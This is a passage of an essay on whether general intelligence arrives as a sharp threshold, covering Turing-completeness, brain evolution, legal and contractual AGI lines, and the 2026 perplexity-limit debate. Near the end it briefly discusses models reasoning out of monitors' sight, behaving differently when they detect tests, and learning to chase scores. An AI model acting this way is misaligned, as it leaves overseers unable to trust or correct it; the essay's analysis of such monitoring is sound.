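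This is weaker evidence than it seems. Anything that works reliably has some regular mechanism, as cfoster0 pointed out, and patient investigators can uncover it piece by piece. Much of nature baffled people for most of history, and they came to understand it by accumulating knowledge and passing it on. We would also have trouble noticing an idea that no human could have.

### Turing-completeness is cheap

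Even if general intelligence resembles Turing-completeness, the comparison may not support a late and dramatic jump, because some very simple systems that nobody calls intelligent are Turing-complete. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors, so a table with eight entries describes all the system's rules. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation. A computer with a single type of instruction can do the same.

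cfoster0 suggested that if cognition is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the recurrent neural networks of the mid-1990s. All the progress since then would have come from more memory, better programs and more knowledge, none of which is all-or-nothing.

Ruthenis agreed that the bar for Turing-completeness is low but answered that general intelligence also needs a planning method that can take in any concept the system comes up with. This method would be valuable only to a system that already has a detailed model of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb, which is why early AI researchers never found it by writing programs by hand. Ruthenis considers general intelligence binary because it depends on Turing-completeness, which is binary.

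That last step doesn't follow, because a system that can represent every possible concept may still plan well with some new concepts, badly with others and not at all with most. Its skill in using concepts can come in degrees even though whether it can represent them all is a yes-or-no question. The theoretical agent AIXI plans with every model a computer could run, but cfoster0 noted that practical approximations of it have not brought improvements to match its generality.

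Finite memory also means that, strictly speaking, no physical machine or brain is Turing-complete. Left to run on its own, any machine with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, as must a model with a fixed context window. People call a laptop Turing-complete because its design would be if someone could keep adding memory. Nearly every computer meets that looser standard, so neither standard separates a general intelligence from an ordinary laptop.

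Deutsch replies that people can add memory when they need it, by writing things down or building computers. This is a fair reason to treat humans as universal for practical purposes, but it applies to a person together with external memory, which other systems can also use.

### One more token per step

The same question has come up for language models. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that making a transformer larger does not make it Turing-complete. Most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, including Li and Wang's theorem equating window length with memory, let the context window or the precision of the numbers grow with the input. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window. They compare the models to electronic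 circuits, because an engineer can build a circuit that gives the right answers for any given input length, but no single circuit handles all lengths.

They therefore study a system with three parts. The first two are a fixed transformer and a fixed rule for picking the next token. The third, which they call the context manager, is the software that decides what text the transformer sees at each step. Keeping the transformer fixed and changing only the context manager gives very different results:

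| What the context manager does | Computing power of the system |
|---|---|
| Replaces the text with a summary when the window is full | At most that of a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| Adds each new token at the end of the text and drops one from the front | That of a machine with memory proportional to the input |
| Does the same but may add two tokens per step | Turing-complete |
| Reads from and writes to an external memory | Turing-complete |

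The last two results come from earlier work by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues. The two-token result assumes that the network can compute any rule for turning two tokens into two more. Cui and colleagues have proved this only for a single output token.

A system that relies on summaries has limited power because everything it remembers has to fit in one window. It can't reliably check whether two strings are identical, or whether one number is the sum of two others, when the strings and numbers can be any length. In the second arrangement, the window slides along a text of any length. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the text can never become longer than the input. If a step can add two tokens, the text and the memory can grow without limit.

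Turing-completeness is an all-or-nothing property, and here it depends on one small change that has nothing to do with the number of parameters. If general intelligence did require Turing-completeness, a company could make a model meet that requirement by rewriting the software around it. The company could also let the model run computer programs, which, as Cui and colleagues note, makes the system Turing-complete whatever network it contains. In that case, we would learn about the programming language and very little about the network.

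The difference would also be hard to see in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 1 million tokens can hold about 10^5,000,000 different texts. A system with that many possible states is still finite, but its limit would show only on extremely long or unusual problems. Cui and colleagues also point out that Turing-completeness concerns only what a system could compute, not whether it can learn to find a solution and use it reliably.

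### A smooth trend can cross a line

Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but rejected most of the conclusions Ruthenis draws from it. The commenter argued that the qualities behind universality, such as the complexity and generality of a model's learned rules of thumb, increase fairly steadily. A system becomes universal when these qualities pass a certain level, and nothing dramatic has to happen when they do. The commenter thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal.

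Ruthenis replied that crossing the line makes a system self-sustaining. Until then, training or trial and error has to correct its rules of thumb. Afterward, it can build one abstraction on another by itself, and this soon becomes its main way of thinking. The commenter agreed that this would start a new feedback loop but saw no reason to expect it to be much more powerful than existing ones, such as AI tools that help researchers build better AI. Ruthenis answered that thinking is faster than experimenting, and that existing data probably contain many discoveries nobody has made. For example, AI systems that predict how proteins fold found better methods than people had.

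A third commenter suggested a simple mathematical picture. Suppose that each improvement a system makes to itself leads to r further improvements, which each lead to r more. Starting from one improvement, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1

| r | Total improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Here r rises smoothly, but the eventual outcome is completely different depending on whether r is below or above 1. The difference takes time to appear. After ten rounds, a system with r = 0.99 has made about 9.6 improvements and one with r = 1.01 has made about 10.5. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are about 100 and 2.1 million. Someone who tested both systems early on would find them almost identical. So a sharp cutoff of this type could exist without any abrupt change in what systems can do when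 they cross it.

This supports the second commenter's view about the moment of crossing. It also supports Ruthenis's view about the long run, as long as r stays above 1. But r might fall, because later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones.

### A hidden jump before a visible one

Ruthenis distinguishes a jump in mechanism, when the core of general intelligence forms, from a later jump in visible ability. At first the core may have little computing power, the system may seldom use it, and old habits may override it. Modern humans, for example, had their present brain size for thousands of years before they started civilizations.

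Deutsch describes a similar but much longer delay. Our ancestors made clothes and campfires before modern humans existed, and he thinks nobody can learn such skills from others without understanding what each action is for. He concludes that these ancestors could already think. Yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, which he blames on cultures that punished every departure from tradition.

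The delay gives the all-or-nothing view an answer to the objection that ability seems to have grown gradually, but it also makes the view hard to test. By Ruthenis's own account, a weak AGI looks much like an advanced system that isn't an AGI, and only better tools for examining a network's internal workings could tell them apart. When a commenter asked how we know that humans are general, the answer relied mostly on introspection and partly on the fact that nobody has found anything people can't model.

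Ruthenis compares the arrival of AGI to grokking, the delayed generalization of some small networks. In the addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, a gradual internal change preceded the sudden improvement in performance. If general intelligence forms in the same way, it will be different in kind from what came before but have no exact starting point.

### Human and animal minds

People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so both sides appeal to how it arose in them. In 1871 Charles Darwin described the difference between human and animal minds as "one of degree and not of kind". In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that he was wrong. They accept that animals are good at learning how things look and what follows what, but they think only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird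 is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

Some experiments seem to show animals doing this too. In one task, an animal sees a sample such as AA and must choose BB over CD, because AA and BB are both pairs of identical items. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of it. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed just by judging how varied each display looks.

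An experiment with two baboons and two people supports them. Both species learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters then cut the samples to two icons, the people did as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance on "different" while still recognizing "same". Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains why. It is 0 bits when all the icons are alike, 4 bits for 16 different icons and only 1 bit for two different icons. The baboons apparently found an entropy of 1 bit hard to tell from 0, whereas people treat any difference at all as "different".

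Penn and colleagues also grant that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they call explaining how the human mind could have evolved in plausible steps an important challenge. They describe the discontinuity as a difference in the degree to which minds approximate an ideal symbol-processing system. They therefore see a difference in kind without a sharp cutoff, like the one between fish and the land animals that evolved from them.

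The journal published replies alongside the article. In *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), Bownds writes that most of them vigorously opposed it and that several cited flexible reasoning in dolphins and birds. In *Taking symbols for granted?* (2008), the psychologist Gary Lupyan accepted that animals don't handle such relations as people do, but asked whether external symbol systems were responsible for the difference. Penn and colleagues had argued that the gap is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. The answer matters because symbols and culture can accumulate gradually while brains stay the same.

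*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) offers the simplest explanation for why the gap looks like a jump, which is that all our closest relatives are extinct. If someone removed every pile between ten grains and a million, the heap would also seem like a separate kind of thing. Comparing living species therefore can't tell us how abrupt the change was, though the extinctions don't show that it was gradual.

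### What neuron counts show

If a jump came from size alone, human brains should stand out in size. They are not the largest, and they don't have the most neurons either:

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
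| African elephant | about 250 billion | 5.6 billion |

*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the total neuron counts for humans, chimpanzees and elephants, and *The elephant brain in numbers* gives the cortex counts for chimpanzees and elephants. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The whale figures come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included Suzana Herculano-Houzel, broke down half of a 2.7-kilogram brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, marked the neurons' nuclei with an antibody, counted nuclei in samples and doubled the result to estimate the whole brain.

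Humans rank first only in the number of cortical neurons, and even that is disputed. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the cortex of pilot whales, more than twice the human figure. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues think such counts sampled too little tissue, and their own count for the minke whale is a quarter of an earlier one. By their method, a pilot whale should have only about 3 billion, but they examined one minke whale and no pilot whales. If the figure of 37.2 billion is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain what is special about people.

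Human neuron counts are also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the total at 61 to 99 billion. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of the human cortex found ranges of 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of this spread must come from differences in method, but individuals within a single study differed by a factor of about two, which is as large as the estimated gap between the average human and the average chimpanzee. A count of cortical neurons therefore can't mark the point at which a brain becomes generally intelligent unless many people fall below it or other things matter too.

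Neuron counts support a difference of degree more than a difference of kind. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarizes research showing that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Suppose our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived 5 million years ago and had 28 billion neurons, and that the number rose steadily to 86 billion. With 25 years to a generation, each generation would have had about 290,000 more neurons than the last, an increase of 0.001 percent. An increase that small would not have made any child clearly more intelligent than their parents.

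The total increase, from 28 to 86 billion neurons, is still small by the standards of AI. It is about threefold, whereas GPT-3's largest version is more than 1,000 times the size of its smallest. If size was the main cause, our species' abilities rose very steeply with brain size, even though every step was tiny.

### The argument from our ancestors

Many people take this as a forecast for AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* outlines the argument, which starts from the fact that humans are far more successful than other apes although little evolutionary time separates them. If evolution made such a large gain from a small change near the human level, AI developers might too.

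Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain why humans live all over the planet while chimpanzees, which are almost the same genetically, do not. He adds that Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than ours, yet their technology barely changed in 100,000 years. He concludes that their minds were more specialized than our general one. But by Deutsch's account, people who could think perfectly well also went for ages without progress, so slow technological change is poor evidence of a lesser mind.

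AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives two reasons for doubt:

- Evolution did not select for physics or engineering. It selected for surviving and reproducing in the short term, and by that standard early humans may not have been so far ahead of their relatives. A process that aimed at human-style achievements from the start might have produced a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse.
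- Humans may owe their success to groups more than to individual brains, because language lets them share what each person discovers.

The first reason is especially relevant to language models. Developers train and select them for the abilities people care about, so those abilities may improve steadily, whereas they evolved late. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as much as they could, so they couldn't suddenly add enough to cause a jump.

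The group also asked how common jumps are across technology, measuring each by how many years of earlier progress it equaled. It had confirmed only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, though it had not finished looking. It considered the argument from brains weak but said it could become compelling if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for all along. Penn and colleagues provide some evidence of a radical difference, but no evidence that evolution had been selecting for the abilities involved.

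### AI mathematics and the claim about recombination

In 2023, Ruthenis judged that language models produced only variations on what people already knew, and counted the absence of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence for this. That evidence no longer exists, because results in 2026, such as the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, settled questions that experts could not.

The essay predicted that scaling up language models would not lead to general intelligence, and that a system short of general intelligence would not contribute new results to research. It is now hard to accept both predictions, because the models of 2026 have contributed such results. The second prediction has failed unless these models are generally intelligent, and if they are, the first is in doubt.

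Ruthenis could keep the first by saying that the new results are recombinations, and had already made the argument for this in the discussion of the essay. No human knows everything that humanity knows, so a biologist who needs an idea from physics may have to rediscover it, which takes real creativity. A model has been trained on both fields and only has to connect them. A proof could then be new to everyone without containing a new abstraction.

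This may be true of some of the results, and we can't tell from a correct proof how its author found it. But if recombining stored ideas can overturn a central assumption of computer science, then a system that only recombines is not limited in the way described in the essay. The difference in kind might still exist, but we could no longer use it to predict which problems a system can solve.

A better reply is to give up the first prediction and keep the binary claim. The models of 2026 differ from those of 2023 in more than size, since they write long chains of thought, run programs and keep notes. In the same discussion, Ruthenis expected that an AGI would need to be able to reprogram itself while running, and allowed that a transformer might in principle do this by treating its own text as a program. Chain of thought is at least similar, since what a model writes changes what it computes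 next. On this reading, some systems may already have become generally intelligent, but not through extra parameters alone.

One commenter proposed an experiment that would test the tree of modules more directly than any proof. Developers would remove every trace of some field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training text. They would then give the model the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it invented something equivalent. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the model can build abstractions nobody stored in it. Failure would show much less, because most people couldn't invent a field of science either.

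## Laws, contracts and definitions that set a line

Lawmakers and companies can't wait for experiments to show whether a model builds its own abstractions. Developers need to know whether a law about general-purpose models covers theirs, and the parties to a contract that changes when AI becomes generally intelligent need a way to decide when that has happened. People can agree on a cutoff even where there is no natural one.

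Most countries set the voting age at 18, although nobody's judgment suddenly matures on that birthday. The rule works well because officials can easily check a date of birth, whereas testing everyone's judgment would be slow and open to abuse.

Supervaluationists would say that a stipulation picks one of the reasonable ways to make a vague word exact. The tolerance premise is then false for the new term, since a single day does turn someone into a legal adult, but it remains just as plausible for the word "mature". A stipulated line therefore only has to serve its purpose, even if the thing it measures doesn't change at that point. It fails if it puts too many cases on the wrong side or if people can easily get around it.

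### A billion parameters in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming an official size at which a model becomes general. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that, under Recital 98 in the Act's explanatory preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general in this sense. Self-supervision means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, as language models do.

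Under the recital, generality "could, inter alia" depend on the number of parameters, so having a billion is one kind of evidence for generality and not the definition. "A large amount of data" is vague, and the recital doesn't specify whether to count all the parameters a mixture-of-experts model stores or only those it uses per token.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use training computation instead. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions, the line is 10²³ arithmetic operations, up from 10²² in the draft. The model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video.

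A standard approximation shows how these lines relate to size:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which gives these results for three of them:

| Version of GPT-3 | Training operations | A billion parameters | Draft line, 10²² | Final line, 10²³ |
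|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²¹ | Above | Below | Below |
| 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | Above | Above | Below |
| 175 billion parameters | 3.2 × 10²³ | Above | Above | Above |

When the Commission raised the line, the middle version stayed the same network, but fewer developers would have to assume that the rules applied to them. By the same formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations.

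Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the Commission treats the criterion as only indicative and excludes models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. A transcription model produces text, so with enough training it could meet both parts of the criterion and still fall outside the definition. A model below the line can meet the definition if it is general and competent enough.

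A separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations concerns systemic risk, and models above it may face additional obligations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of that amount. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the EU market because of its reach. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so this standard rises as the best models improve, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

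The Commission can also consider other evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria from an annex to the Act, which include benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy and access to tools. A model is also presumed to have a high market impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That number is also set by law, but it measures how many businesses a failure could affect, not intelligence.

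### The objection from efficient small models

Critics can object that any fixed line on size or computation will misclassify efficient models, because the size needed for a given score keeps falling. For example, training a network with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² operations, just under the Commission's line. Another trillion tokens would put the network over it, probably with little change in what the network can do. Better training data might improve the network much more without adding any operations.

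The problem also affects frontier models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as its main reporting threshold, and a rule with that threshold would have missed most of these models.

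Regulators use the computation threshold only as a starting point. They can include a capable model below it and exclude a narrow one above it, and Orrick expects them to revise the guidelines as technology advances. Measuring computation also has a practical advantage over measuring ability, because a developer can estimate computation before training begins but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

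The threshold works well for large developers, who know in advance that they must comply or explain why they don't need to. It works less well for a surprisingly capable small model. Its developer has little reason to come forward, and if the Commission notices the model, it must decide whether the model's generality is "significant", the vague question the threshold was meant to avoid. The threshold makes such disputes rarer but doesn't resolve those that remain. That justifies using it as a filter, but it is not evidence that models become general at a billion parameters or at 10²³ operations.

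### A contract that depended on general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI tried using general intelligence itself as the line. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Each part of that definition has borderline cases, and a lot of money could have depended on how one of them was decided.

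Until October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft let OpenAI alone determine that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies also required the systems to be capable of earning OpenAI's early investors their maximum returns, about $100 billion. This is a poor test of intelligence, because an extremely general system could still earn little if competitors offered equally good ones at low prices. But the clause also had to protect investors, and the number made sense for that purpose because their rights would not end until OpenAI could pay them everything it had promised.

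In October 2025 the companies brought in judges. From then on, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, as Microsoft (2025) announced. The announcement gave neither the members of the panel nor the test they would apply. Several rights depended on the decision:

- Microsoft's exclusive license, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
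- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The agreement also limited the computation Microsoft could use for its models if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI had declared AGI. Those limits were well above the computation used for the leading models of the time.

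A panel can decide a particular case without finding a general boundary, as a jury does when it decides whether a driver took reasonable care. The panel's verdict would have fixed the date when payments stopped, even if the experts thought the system had become general gradually over several years.

OpenAI and Microsoft then largely removed the need to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but the main rights that had depended on it now depend on dates or have ended.

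### Definitions with a score

Researchers who want to track progress have a different need from companies dividing revenue, and a scale can serve them better than a single line. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system separately for how broad its abilities are and how well it performs. For performance, they compare it with adults who have the relevant skill:

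| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Deep Blue reached the virtuoso level by this standard, but only as a narrow system. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the first level of general systems, because it was competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most. The percentiles are convenient round numbers, and nobody claims that a system starts to work differently between the 89th and the 90th. The framework also doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must do well, so two people could apply it to the same model and reach different levels.

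Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made these choices explicit in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence among psychologists, and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
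|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth. Other reasonable weights would give different totals. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those first three abilities counted double, its score would rise from 57 to 66 percent. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, its score would fall to zero because GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a sum can hide such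 a gap, since a system with 90 points could still have a form of amnesia.

The number of points available within each ability is also a choice. Mathematics has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 already scored all 10. A later model that answers questions no mathematician could answer would also score 10. This is sensible if the aim is to compare AI with a well-educated adult, but the total can stay the same while some abilities improve enormously.

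Under this definition, a system is AGI only if it scores all 100 points. Requiring the maximum avoids having to justify a cutoff of 80 rather than 79, but it makes the standard very strict. A deaf person could lose all 10 points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The strictness makes more sense if the definition is used as a checklist of what AI still lacks, and the low scores for memory are more informative than the total.

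Someone using the definition must also decide what counts as part of the system. An agent that keeps notes between context windows can recall what it did last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call very long contexts and external search workarounds for missing memory, and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. A company that only wants the agent to finish its work has no reason to exclude such aids from the system.

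### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a line that developers would agree not to cross. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the training loss. He also published the company's figures, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reported that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at losses below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right next token rose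 only from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model that solved open problems.

The figures can't establish that this is a steep transition, although it looks like one. They come from a short series of models that also differed in their later training. Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable.

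The proposal doesn't need a natural threshold, however. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed loss until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they proposed limits that could change as safeguards improve. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

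A limit on loss would cover some efficient models that a limit on size or computation misses. If a developer gets the same loss from a smaller network, that network still reaches the limit. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes results on many benchmarks. ITHome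 reports these figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had hardly any difference in loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

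Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. To stay on the permitted side, for instance, a company might leave out training text that resembled the test, so that its model's loss on the test stayed high while the model improved at everything else. Even an honest company would have reason to shift its effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue other unintended goals.

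These are strong objections to loss as a measure of ability, but the limit's stated purpose is to ensure that models can be monitored. A model such as o3 gets much of its extra ability by writing out its reasoning, which monitors can read. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. So a limit that stops GPT-4.5 before o3 is not necessarily a mistake. That depends on how closely loss tracks hidden reasoning, which the index scores don't measure.

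Pachocki had already acknowledged several of the measure's weaknesses, including that developers use different test data and that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Changes in how models split text into tokens can also affect the figures, as Mowshowitz notes, so two companies that agreed on a limit of 0.7 might be agreeing to different things.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks given after all training is complete and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He also proposes outside auditors based at AI companies, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor. Evasion tests fit the limit's purpose better than measuring loss on OpenAI's code, but models can increasingly detect tests, so a good result may partly reflect how a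 model behaves when it detects one.

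## The 2026 claim that current models are generally intelligent

In February, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models are generally intelligent. They reasoned that people can often recognize a clear case of something without agreeing on where the line is. The four work on philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego.

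Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already made the claim in 2023, in the Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose machine. Later models would similarly improve on the first ones, they argued, but the first ones were already general.

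### Clear cases without a boundary

Chen and colleagues accept in their *Nature* essay that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Humans nevertheless clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators clearly lack it. The essay starts from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that Chen and colleagues look for breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

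They then remove requirements that people don't meet. No one knows everything or has mastered every field, so a machine doesn't have to either. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass everyone. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

This approach avoids the heap argument. Someone can call a million grains a heap without knowing the size of the smallest heap, and a network with trillions of parameters could be a clear case of intelligence even if nobody can name the smallest intelligent network. But a series without a sharp line also has borderline cases, and current models could be among them. To show that they are clear cases, Chen and colleagues need evidence, which they sort into three tiers:

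| Tier | What it requires | Met by February 2026, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 Turing test in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. General intelligence does not require meeting the third tier, since very few people would meet it. Chen and colleagues add that we credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models.

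The claim's proponents answer several familiar objections with comparisons. Models rarely act unprompted, but the Oracle of Delphi also only answered questions. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a year.

Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies fits badly with their definition of general intelligence. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that they define it by what humans can do but call it biased to require a human ability such as moving around. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought they had missed why people connect intelligence with bodies and goals. On one plausible view, a general intelligence has to learn from the results of its actions and form new goals when its situation changes.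 Coding agents partly meet the first condition, because they run programs and respond to the results. The second is harder to meet, and Chen and colleagues concede that even agents usually act only when a user gives them a task.

### The third tier since February

When the essay appeared, there was little evidence at the third tier. In the discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, a commenter quoted a new paper about AI solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems. Another commenter saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models, because they interpolate between known examples and fail when they have to extrapolate.

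AI then solved increasingly famous math problems. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and released 706 further results together in October.

Later in October came the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which someone has to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows at least as fast as e^(cn), for some fixed number c above zero. OpenAI's model found a faster method on October 16, and the company checked the proof by computer the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026)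 gives its running time as roughly

e^(n / √(log n))

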